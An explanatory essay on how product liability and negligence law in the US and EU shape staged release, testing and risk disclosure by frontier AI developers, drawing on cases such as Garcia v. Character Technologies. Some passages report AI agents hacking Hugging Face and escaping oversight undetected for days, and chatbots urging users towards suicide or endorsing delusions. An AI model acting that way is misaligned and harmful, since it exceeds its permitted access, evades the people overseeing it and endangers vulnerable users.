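# How product liability law affects staged release and risk disclosure by frontier AI developers

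## Product liability and the release of an AI model

Product liability law requires makers and sellers to pay for harm that their defective products cause. Courts developed it for goods such as power tools, cars and drugs, but it now also bears on how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, release each new model. Suppose a developer's tests show that a finished model gives a beginner real help with a dangerous virus, or sometimes encourages a distressed user to harm himself. The developer can release the model to everyone, release it to a few users, or wait. The choice affects how many people get hurt, who can sue the company afterwards, and what they can prove.

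Developers get such results and publish some of them in system cards, the reports that accompany a model and describe its tests, capabilities, risks and safeguards. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites two from OpenAI. The company reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models could give that help.

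### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release is a middle course in which the developer first gives the model to a few users, or limits what it will do, and widens access as evidence comes in. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats the time between stages as a chance to lower risk, such as by watching for malicious users and studying possible harms, and warns that serious research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In post-release monitoring, the developer continues to track how people use the model and what goes wrong once it is in general use, and can then change or withdraw it.

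An early example of staged release is GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news stories, impersonate others by email and flood social media with abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

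Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that OpenAI used the nine months to have four research institutions study the model, after long negotiations over the terms of access. Cornell University studied how easily generated disinformation deceives people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. OpenAI staff meanwhile monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, most of them with little technical understanding, and nobody making visible progress towards it. This is decent evidence about amateurs but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who do not plan in public forums.

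OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, giving everyone a small model first and a bigger one later. With their recent models, Anthropic and OpenAI have instead varied who may use a given model and for what. Under either approach, the developer does not fully control the timetable. Before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, a group of students published a similar model of their own, partly to show that they could. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the model itself leaked 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts.

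### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, the most general remedy for someone injured by the release of an AI model is a negligence claim, which seeks to hold a party liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical case that shows the parts of such a claim. A company releases a powerful general-purpose AI system without carefully checking how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to write a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage.

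A victim who sues needs four things:

- **Duty.** The company owed the victim reasonable care. This is usually the easy part where the loss is physical injury or property damage, because everyone owes such care to the people they foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract.
- **Breach.** The company fell short of that care, here by skipping the checks and the safeguards.
- **Causation.** The breach brought about the injury, and the link between them was close enough for a court to count it.
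- **Damage.** The victim suffered a loss that courts compensate.

Causation is the most difficult issue. In the hypothetical, the criminal could not have written the worm without the system, or with a properly safeguarded version of it. A real victim may never learn that an AI model was involved. She must also show that the careless part of the company's conduct caused her injury. If the company carelessly skipped a test, Ramakrishnan explains, she must show that the test would have led it to withhold the model or add an effective safeguard. Courts sometimes relax this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Where a third party directly caused the harm, the company can argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, but this is harder to argue when the industry itself warns of misuse.

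The same requirement applies in product liability. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), a driver broke both ankles in a collision that tore a front wheel loose and, by her account, drove the floor of her Camaro up into her feet. General Motors argued that the crash would have broken her ankles in any car. The Supreme Court of California agreed that the company would owe nothing for the defect if that were true, but it upheld the jury's $1.65 million award.

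In a product claim, the claimant shows a defect in the product instead of a breach of care. It is unsettled whether an AI model is a product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American case law, sorts defects into three kinds, and the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) illustrates each with a decided case. A manufacturing defect is an error in making one unit that causes it to depart from its design. In the example, a child burned himself with a disposable lighter whose safety latch had apparently fallen out. A design defect is present in every unit, as when a worker injured his hand in an industrial machine that had no barrier guard. His employer was able to fit one after the accident. A warning defect is missing or inadequate information. A smoke detector's maker had mentioned that the device works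 badly in the "dead air space" near the corners of a room, but only in a seven-page pamphlet of small, tight print. A family who had mounted their detector in the wrong place died in a fire.

Manufacturing defects will rarely be at issue for AI. Copies of a model are identical, so if one copy tends to encourage suicidal users to harm themselves, they all do. That looks like a design defect, or perhaps a failure to warn. Ramakrishnan likewise thinks that "manufacturing defect" is probably the wrong label even for egregious flaws in a model. The distinction matters because product liability is strictest for manufacturing defects.

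### Why "strict" liability is often close to negligence

Strict liability requires a defendant to pay for harm without proof of carelessness. American courts began applying it to products in the 1960s. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California held a toolmaker strictly liable after a piece of wood flew out of a lathe and struck the user's forehead. Two years later the American Law Institute wrote the rule into an earlier Restatement, under which the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product is liable even if he "has exercised all possible care". CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook, reprints the text. Most states adopted the rule.

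According to the Congressional Research Service, many courts now apply strict liability to manufacturing defects but judge design and warnings by a negligence standard, though they often still cite the old rule and call the result strict. When a lighter leaves the factory without its latch, a court can compare it with the maker's own specification and doesn't need to ask how careful the factory was. A design has no such specification behind it, so a court has to decide how safe the product should have been. This usually means comparing the danger with the cost of removing it, which is also how courts decide whether a company was careless.

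Under the **risk-utility test**, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given what a safer design would have cost and how much less useful it would have made the product. In the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), falling lumber had injured a man operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground. His expert said that the loader was too narrow to be stable and should have had outriggers, arms that extend to the ground on either side. The manufacturer's experts replied that no competing loader of similar reach had them, and that they would turn the loader into a crane. A jury applying the test has to weigh how likely and how serious the accident was, whether outriggers were feasible, what they would cost, and whether they would make the loader less useful.

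Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary user would expect. In *Soule*, the Supreme Court of California ruled that a Camaro's design had to be judged by weighing risks and benefits instead, because jurors don't know from experience how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a bus passenger was thrown from her seat in a sharp turn, with no grab bar within easy reach. Her photographs of the inside of the bus were enough for the jury to decide the case without expert testimony, since jurors know from experience what a bus should offer a passenger to hold.

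AI cases could fall on both sides of that line. A juror doesn't need an engineer's help to decide that a chatbot should not urge a child towards suicide. A dispute over whether a model's safeguards against hacking requests were good enough, given the burden stronger ones would have put on legitimate users, would be much more like the wheel bracket case.

States differ in how they use the two tests. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half have dropped or restricted consumer expectations in favour of risk-utility. New York uses risk-utility for strict liability claims and consumer expectations for claims that the seller broke an implied promise of safety (Ausili 1999, *Denny v. Ford*). The 1998 Restatement goes furthest, applying risk-utility to design and warning claims whether the claimant pleads negligence or strict liability. Cupp and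 Polage, in *The Rhetoric of Strict Products Liability Versus Negligence*, see this choice as reflecting a strong trend among the states. The Restatement's wording on warnings is nearly that of negligence, since a product is defective if "reasonable" instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence leaves it not reasonably safe.

Product liability is still strict in some respects. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California told juries to judge the product in hindsight, not the manufacturer's conduct. A company that took every precaution it could think of may therefore still lose in California if the trial shows that its design carried more preventable danger than its benefits justified.

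Product liability law varies between US states because it is mainly state common law, which judges develop case by case and state legislatures sometimes amend. The European Union has a single text, Directive 2024/2853, the Product Liability Directive (PLD), which member states write into their national law. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product.

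### How the law reaches the release decision

A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages for losses such as medical bills, lost earnings, damaged property, and pain and suffering. A court may add punitive damages if the defendant's conduct was outrageous, which includes reckless indifference to the rights of others. What the company knew before release therefore affects both whether it is liable and how much it must pay.

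At the moment of release none of this has happened yet, and to the company it is a cost with some probability attached:

expected payment = chance of harm × chance that a court holds the developer liable × damages

Most cases settle before judgment, but the formula is still a fair guide because each side bargains based on what a court would probably award. The formula leaves out lawyers' fees and lost reputation.

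The second factor in the formula needs care. Suppose, with invented figures, that an immediate general release carries a 2% chance of an accident that costs its victims $400 million, and that the victims would have a 50% chance of winning full compensation. The company could halve the chance of the accident by releasing to a few users first and fixing the problems that emerge, or it could leave the danger unchanged and make victims half as likely to prove their case.

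| | Chance of harm | Chance of liability | Developer's expected payment | Victims' expected loss before compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate general release | 2% | 50% | $4 million | $8 million |
| Harm made less likely | 1% | 50% | $2 million | $4 million |
| Liability made harder to prove | 2% | 25% | $2 million | $8 million |

The company saves $2 million either way, but only the first way prevents accidents. Whether liability law makes the release of AI models safer depends on which way it makes cheaper.

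Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that good precautions reduce both the chance of an accident and the chance that the company is held liable if one happens, because it can show a court that it took reasonable care. A lower chance of liability is therefore not always a sign of evasion. The problem lies with steps that weaken the claimant's evidence without protecting anyone. For example, a company that never tests for a danger has no document showing that it knew of the danger.

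The way a developer releases a model can have the same effect. Ramakrishnan compares a model that people use through the developer's own servers, which can log their requests, with one that anyone can download. The downloadable model carries a greater risk of misuse because people can remove its safeguards. But if a criminal uses a downloaded copy to attack a company's computers, there may be no log showing which model he used, and the victims will struggle to prove that it was this developer's.

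## Which kinds of release the law covers

A product liability claim can succeed only if a product caused the harm and the defendant supplied that product. A developer that is still testing a model in-house may not have supplied it to anyone, and a court may regard a chatbot on a website as a service rather than a product.

In the United States, supply means a sale or other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan notes that, under the 1998 Restatement, commercial distribution includes giving a product away to promote its use or to help another part of the company's business.

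In the EU, the PLD (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) applies once a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies the product in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. It puts a product into service when it first uses the product commercially in the Union without having placed it on the market. The PLD covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

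### Whether a model is a product

The PLD counts software as a product, whether it is downloaded or hosted. American law is less clear. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also includes things such as electricity when they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible property. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. One court rejected a product liability claim by a mother who alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. Chatbots are hard to classify because people use them like tools, but they usually cause harm through words.

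The first major ruling on such a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants had asked for dismissal before trial, so the court assumed that the complaint was true. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. The complaint, brought by his mother, Megan Garcia, says he became attached to a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and withdrew to his bedroom. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what would happen if he came home to her right now. The character urged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

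Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. The court distinguished Garcia's allegations about what the characters had said about sex and suicide from her allegations about the app's design. She alleged that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering. The court ruled that Character.AI was a product insofar as her claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. It relied partly on an earlier Florida ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a case alleging that the app had distracted a driver and caused a crash.

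The court also allowed the negligence claim, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control that risk. Garcia could therefore have pursued this claim even if the court had called the app a service.

The line between app and expression is difficult to draw for a chatbot, since a character's stutter reaches the user as words. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, would instead treat an output as a product if a court can judge its safety without examining how the provider behaved. He proposes this test in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026). A company that markets an AI companion to teenagers implies that talking to it is reasonably safe, and a court can test that by reading the conversations. AI-written fiction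 carries no implied promise that it is true, so Geistfeld would treat it as a service. On this view, a general-purpose model can be a product for some uses and a service for others.

*Garcia* never reached a higher court. In July 2025, the judge refused to certify an early appeal (National Law Review). In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this and related suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The ruling is therefore one trial court's view, based on unproven allegations.

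Other courts disagree about whether software in general is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 ruling by a Missouri appeals court that Lyft's app is a product. In 2023 a federal court in California accepted that some design features of social media platforms could be products, while a California state court held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them proceed.

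Courts may next address whether product liability law covers chatbots in the suits over ChatGPT. OpenAI's filings in the California cases call it a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. An order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused challenges to the pleadings, the stage at which the Florida court ruled in *Garcia*. In April 2026 a federal judge in California let a separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI go ahead with claims in both strict liability and negligence. The ruling gives claimants only limited support, because the judge was deciding only whether a similar suit in state court was reason to halt the federal one, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains. Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google, which a father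 is suing over his son's suicide, argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability.

Not all claimants treat AI as a product. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiff treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service and accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would classify AI systems as products.

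### From internal use to open weights

If American courts accept that models are products, the rules apply to the stages of a release roughly as follows. "Yes" means a victim can bring the claim, but she still has to prove it.

| Stage | US product liability | US negligence | EU PLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | No | Yes | Arguably, if the company uses the model commercially in the EU |
| Private access for testers | No | Yes | Unclear |
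| Paid pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted public service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights, commercial motive | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights, no commercial motive | Almost certainly not | Yes, unless a court makes an exception | No |

Ramakrishnan uses hypothetical cases to work through most of the American entries. In one, a developer guards a model poorly, and an employee steals it and uses it to kill many people. In another, a developer uses an unreleased model to try to sell subscriptions to its public chatbots on internet message boards. The model endorses one man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. In both cases, product liability does not apply because the developer has not sold or distributed the model. The victims can still sue in negligence, which does not require a sale.

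European law may reach further, because the PLD treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and the first commercial use of that product in the Union can count as putting it into service. A developer would arguably be covered if its Dublin office ran the message-board model, but not if it used the model only in California with American customers.

Private testing raises the same problem of supply. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer decides that a model is too dangerous for the public and gives a copy to a trusted outside tester, without discovering that a malicious insider works there. The insider steals the model and uses it to cause harm. A victim could sue the developer for failing to vet the tester but would have no product liability claim. In the EU, it would not matter that the tester paid nothing, but the developer could still argue that it sent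 the model out for examination rather than supplying it for "distribution, consumption or use on the Union market".

A paid pilot counts as commercial distribution even if it has only ten customers, because neither the Restatement's definition nor the PLD's sets a minimum number of customers. An unpaid trial would probably count too if the developer ran it to win customers. Whether a restricted release such as Claude Mythos is a test or a commercial distribution would therefore depend on the terms on which each organisation received the model.

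When a developer releases open weights, which anyone can download, its motive can affect whether product liability law applies. Suppose a downloaded model induces a teenager to harm himself because the developer never tested it properly for such behaviour. Ramakrishnan thinks the release is arguably a commercial distribution if the developer gave the model away to increase demand for something else it sells, as companies sometimes do, and almost certainly not one if it had no such motive. Courts could stretch the rule to cover both kinds of release, but product liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who built the free model into an app and put it online might then be liable for a flaw he had no part in creating.

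The PLD similarly excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion does not protect a business that builds such a model into its own commercial product, since a manufacturer is liable for defective components it integrates. A person also becomes liable as a model's manufacturer if they substantially modify it outside the original developer's control, for example by removing its safeguards, and then put it on the market. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer has that ability for a model on its own servers, and this affects its duties after release.

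### When the fault is not in the model

Product liability may fit a case badly even after an ordinary commercial release, because the company's mistake may lie in how it tested the model, chose its users or monitored their use. Ramakrishnan compares California's jury instructions for design defect and negligence cases. Jurors applying the risk-utility test in a design case compare the product with a safer design, while those in a negligence case consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

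The jury instruction on design suits some claims about AI. If a developer gives a model standing instructions to please its users, and the model then endorses a user's delusions, a jury can sensibly consider whether different instructions would have been safer. But developers don't choose most of a model's behaviour this way. Training sets the model's weights by automated trial and error, and a dangerous tendency can survive because nobody tested for it. Jurors would then look for an alternative design when the dispute is about how much testing the company should have done.

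In other cases the model has no flaw. Employees who review suspicious activity may overlook a criminal, or a developer may give a plainly unfit customer a very capable model for which no effective safeguards exist.

Catherine Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan calls probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI, takes the opposite view. In a passage he quotes, she argues that developers' choices, from cleaning the training data to testing the model, could support a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework will sometimes distort the significance of those choices.

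Sharkey's approach works well when a careless process causes a flaw in the product. If poor testing fails to catch a model's tendency to encourage self-harm, the claimant can call that tendency a defect and use the poor testing as evidence. The ChatGPT plaintiffs make this kind of argument, alleging that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design", its tendency to flatter and agree. Her approach is much less useful when a developer gives a sound model to the wrong customer. Staged release consists largely of decisions about who gets access and how closely to monitor them, so negligence is usually the better way to judge whether a developer did it well.

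Claimants in many states can plead negligence and a design defect together. Pleading both helps less than it might, because the same jury hears both claims on the same evidence, and courts may overturn verdicts that seem inconsistent. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case in which a California appeals court held that General Motors could not have designed its Blazer negligently if the design was not defective. A jury that finds no defect in an AI model might therefore hesitate to find that the company was negligent.

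It is also unclear whether product liability covers automated monitoring. Suppose a developer runs a separate model that checks the outputs of all its other models for misuse, and this monitor misses a cyberattack. A victim may have a product claim if the monitor is part of the product the developer sold, but not if it is only an internal tool. Ramakrishnan objects that liability would then depend on technical details unrelated to whether the developer was careful. The European definition of a component is broader, covering any item integrated into a product or inter-connected with it, but it might still exclude a monitor that only reads another model's outputs.

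### A cyberattack on a company

The limits on compensation can matter as much as the definition of supply. For example, a criminal might use a hosted public model to break into a hospital company's network. The company has to replace equipment and loses a week's revenue. A patient is injured because the attack delays her operation, and she also loses family photographs that she had stored on the hospital's system.

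Under the PLD, the patient could claim for her injury and for the photographs if she proved that the model was defective and that the defect caused her losses. The criminal's involvement would not reduce what the developer owed her. The hospital company could claim nothing, because the PLD compensates only individuals. The PLD also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Its closed list of damage does not include pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or damage to property or data. The company would have to rely on other national rules, such as liability for fault, which the PLD leaves in place.

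In the United States the company could sue, but a product claim might fail. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which Ramakrishnan discusses, someone had turned fertiliser into a weapon. A federal appeals court dismissed a victim's claim against the manufacturer because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court applying this reasoning to AI would consider what the model's users expected, and the hospital company was not a user. Negligence law does not focus on the customer in this way, but it offers limited protection against purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should extend that protection to cases in which a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

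In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using internally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who described the attack in August, noted that Anthropic had since admitted that its own models did something similar. Hugging Face would have no American product liability claim, because OpenAI had not distributed the agents, and no PLD claim, because Hugging Face is a company. It could sue for negligence.

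Four advocacy groups are instead suing OpenAI and four other developers under a California statute on unfair business practices. They want a court order, not compensation for the victims. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents escaped and that OpenAI did not discover the attack for days. Several US senators have called for civil and criminal liability for such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

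### What a private stage saves the developer

An American developer that keeps a model private avoids product liability, but the benefit is limited because courts already judge most design and warning claims by something close to negligence, which applies at every stage. The developer benefits mainly because the victim has to prove more. In the message-board example, the injured brother must show what the company did wrong. If the company had sold the model, he might have been able to rely on the model's behaviour alone. Ramakrishnan would remove this difference by letting a negligence claim go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behaviour resembles a crime or is clearly unsafe.

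The exemption also applies however careful the developer is. It covers both a company that secures a model and studies it for six months and one that secures it poorly and immediately uses it in-house. The exemption therefore reduces the chance of liability without reducing the chance of harm. Once the company sells access, it can face product claims for new injuries, however thorough the private stage was. American product law thus leaves private stages uncovered but does little to reward them. If anything, it slightly favours keeping a powerful model for internal use over running a paid pilot, which gets no exemption.

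A company's decision to hold a model back can later count against it. In 2021 Google refused to release the chatbot that Character.AI's founders had built there, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia used this refusal to argue that Google had knowingly helped the founders' new company distribute something dangerous. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the court accepted that such allegations could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. At that stage, the court could not consider evidence of anything Google had done since 2021 to correct the problem.

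## Strict liability or negligence: which makes developers more careful

Some lawyers want frontier developers to pay for harm without proof of carelessness or even of a defect, which is a stricter rule than product liability. Whether this would make developers more careful depends on which of their decisions the rule is meant to change and whether they could afford to pay.

### Care and activity

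Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguishes care (how safely people do something) from activity (how much of it they do). A driver takes care by staying sober and keeping to the speed limit, and his activity is the number of miles he drives. Negligence law mostly examines care. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for every injury he caused, so he would take the long route only when the view was worth more to him than the added danger to others.

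Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can sell a model to three groups of customers. For each group, safeguards cost $1 million and reduce the expected harm to other people from $8 million to $3 million. The developer will buy the safeguards under either rule, because they save it $5 million in compensation per group under strict liability and free it from liability altogether under negligence. But the two rules lead it to serve different numbers of customers.

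| Customers | Profit after safeguards | Expected harm that remains | Profit minus harm | Sale under negligence | Sale under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | $9 million | $3 million | $6 million | Yes | Yes |
| Second group | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | Yes | Yes |
| Third group | $1 million | $3 million | −$2 million | Yes | No |

Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it sells to the third group and earns $1 million while other people bear $3 million in losses. Strict liability makes that sale unprofitable, which is why Shavell thinks it controls activity better. A frontier developer's activity includes how many models it releases, how widely and how soon.

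### Whether frontier development is abnormally dangerous

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to hold frontier developers strictly liable under the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Under that rule, a company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rubble however carefully it worked, and the owner of a pet tiger must pay if it bites a neighbour. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that creating powerful systems that nobody fully understands belongs in the same category.

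Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil thinks frontier training is clearly not in common usage, at least for now, because it takes so much computing power. He expects the dispute to be about the risk that remains despite reasonable care.

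Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would agree. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a gun manufacturer, the Oregon Supreme Court explained that the danger must lie in the activity itself, not in someone's improper use of the product. This objection is good where a criminal misuses a model, but weaker where the developer's own agents do the damage, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because the developer is then the user.

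Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects dangerous AI abilities to become common. In April 2026 he predicted that open models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months.

A legislature could declare the activity abnormally dangerous, as a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do. The legislature would then have to specify which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems a clear case. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that can only find weaknesses in software would also count, and whether it matters if the software is sophisticated or simple. He sees no way to draw the line without considering how much danger each ability adds and how good the reasons are for releasing a model that has it, which courts already do in negligence cases.

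### When nobody knows how to prevent the harm

Weil also argues that negligence law fails where no adequate precaution exists. Writing before GPT-5 came out, he imagined OpenAI doing all the standard testing, and someone then getting round the safeguards and using the model to run a massive internet scam. He expected OpenAI to escape liability, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards would probably fail, because a court would ask only whether it had taken the established precautions. His 2026 manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, applies the argument to emergent harmful behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent".

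Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid, a British judge, made the same point in 1951 when he said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk to others. California's standard jury instruction on negligence does not distinguish between how carefully someone does an activity and whether or how much they do it.

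He thinks a developer would risk punitive damages if it told a jury that it had released a model whose dangerous behaviour it could not prevent. He found no case in which a developer had tried this defence. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

Ramakrishnan is right that a claimant can attack the decision to release, but this gives courts less control over activity than strict liability would. The Pennsylvania rule concerns a drug that nobody should take, whereas most users of a frontier model benefit from it. Judges can also dismiss, on policy grounds, a claim that merely making a product was negligent. In the table above, the developer's sales as a whole do more good than harm, so a jury would probably find the release reasonable. It would be unlikely to examine separately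 the sale to the third group of customers, which strict liability would have stopped.

### Proving that a missing precaution mattered

Weil's forthcoming *Oregon Law Review* article, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, discusses the problem of proving that a skipped test would have prevented the injury. This is especially difficult with a model because nobody can trace its harmful behaviour through its inner workings to the missing test. Under strict liability, a claimant would need to show only that the model injured her.

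Courts have often made allowances for such difficulties. Ramakrishnan describes *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain learned that a crewman was missing and chose not to attempt a rescue. The man had last been seen more than five hours earlier, and nobody could show that a search would have saved him. A federal appeals court still held the defendant liable for full damages. Ramakrishnan expects courts to give similar leeway to a claimant who has strong evidence that an AI developer was careless.

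Weil still has a point about claimants with weak evidence of carelessness, since courts have less reason to help them. But strict liability would not solve every problem of proof. Victims of a cyberattack, for example, would still need to show that the attacker used the defendant's model. Ramakrishnan speculates that judges might even demand stronger proof of causation if they no longer heard evidence of carelessness.

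### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

In the cost comparison above, only the developer gained from a sale. Suppose each group of customers also creates $4 million of benefits for other people, for example by repairing software that everyone relies on. Selling to the third group would then leave society $2 million better off. Negligence allows that sale, but strict liability still prevents it, because the developer has to pay for the harm and cannot collect the benefit to others.

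This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, and he thinks it applies especially to general-purpose models. He imagines one that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would have to pay for the theft, although it could not charge for all the good that other users did with their lessons. Strict liability would also give a developer reason to make its model refuse questions about medicine doses far too often, if it had to pay whenever someone used the answers to harm himself.

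Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes grants, tax credits and prizes to encourage beneficial kinds of AI development. Shavell also recommends combining strict liability with subsidies. In the example, a subsidy of $4 million per group would make the third sale worthwhile again. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could calculate the right amount for a technology with so many uses. A general subsidy would not help with the medicine questions, because the developer would keep the money and still have reason to make the model refuse. The government would have to make the payments depend on the model answering those questions.

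His objection is persuasive for everyday chatbots but less so for an ability such as designing new pathogens, where the possible harm is enormous and few outsiders would miss the benefit. Ramakrishnan considers limiting strict liability to such abilities but still prefers negligence, because some dangerous abilities also help protect people. An openly released hacking model might help defenders more than attackers, though he acknowledges that nobody yet knows which side AI will help more. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) also rejects a single rule and proposes matching the type of liability to the use and the harm.

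### A malfunction as evidence of negligence

Ramakrishnan accepts one argument for strict liability. If a model generates text urging a user to kill himself, it seems unfair to make his family investigate what the company did wrong. But he thinks negligence law can deal with this by letting courts treat the malfunction as evidence of carelessness. Courts already reason this way about some accidents, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone inside was careless.

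For AI, the inference is that the company either neglected a precaution that would have revealed a serious danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. A judge could then tell the jury that it may find the company negligent on this evidence alone. The judge could also go further and tell the jury to find against the company unless the company proves that it probably took reasonable care.

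The inference works only for clear failures. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a lawyer tells a model that he is researching AI liability and learns the height of nearby bridges from it. If he later uses that information to kill himself, the model's answer does not by itself suggest carelessness. A health chatbot that invents plainly false information has malfunctioned, but one that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis may have made a mistake that a good doctor could also make.

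If courts adopted this proposal, negligence and strict liability would give similar results for the clearest failures. The proposal would help least in the cases that most concern Weil, where no existing test could have revealed the model's behaviour. In those cases, the behaviour would not show that the company skipped a test, so the jury would again have to decide whether releasing such a poorly understood model was reasonable.

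### When the developer cannot pay

A developer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. A company with $5 billion in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $5 billion of harm or $200 billion, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability.

He gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% without precautions, and the developer can reduce it by buying a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is the price of the regime plus $5 billion multiplied by the remaining risk. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

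| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

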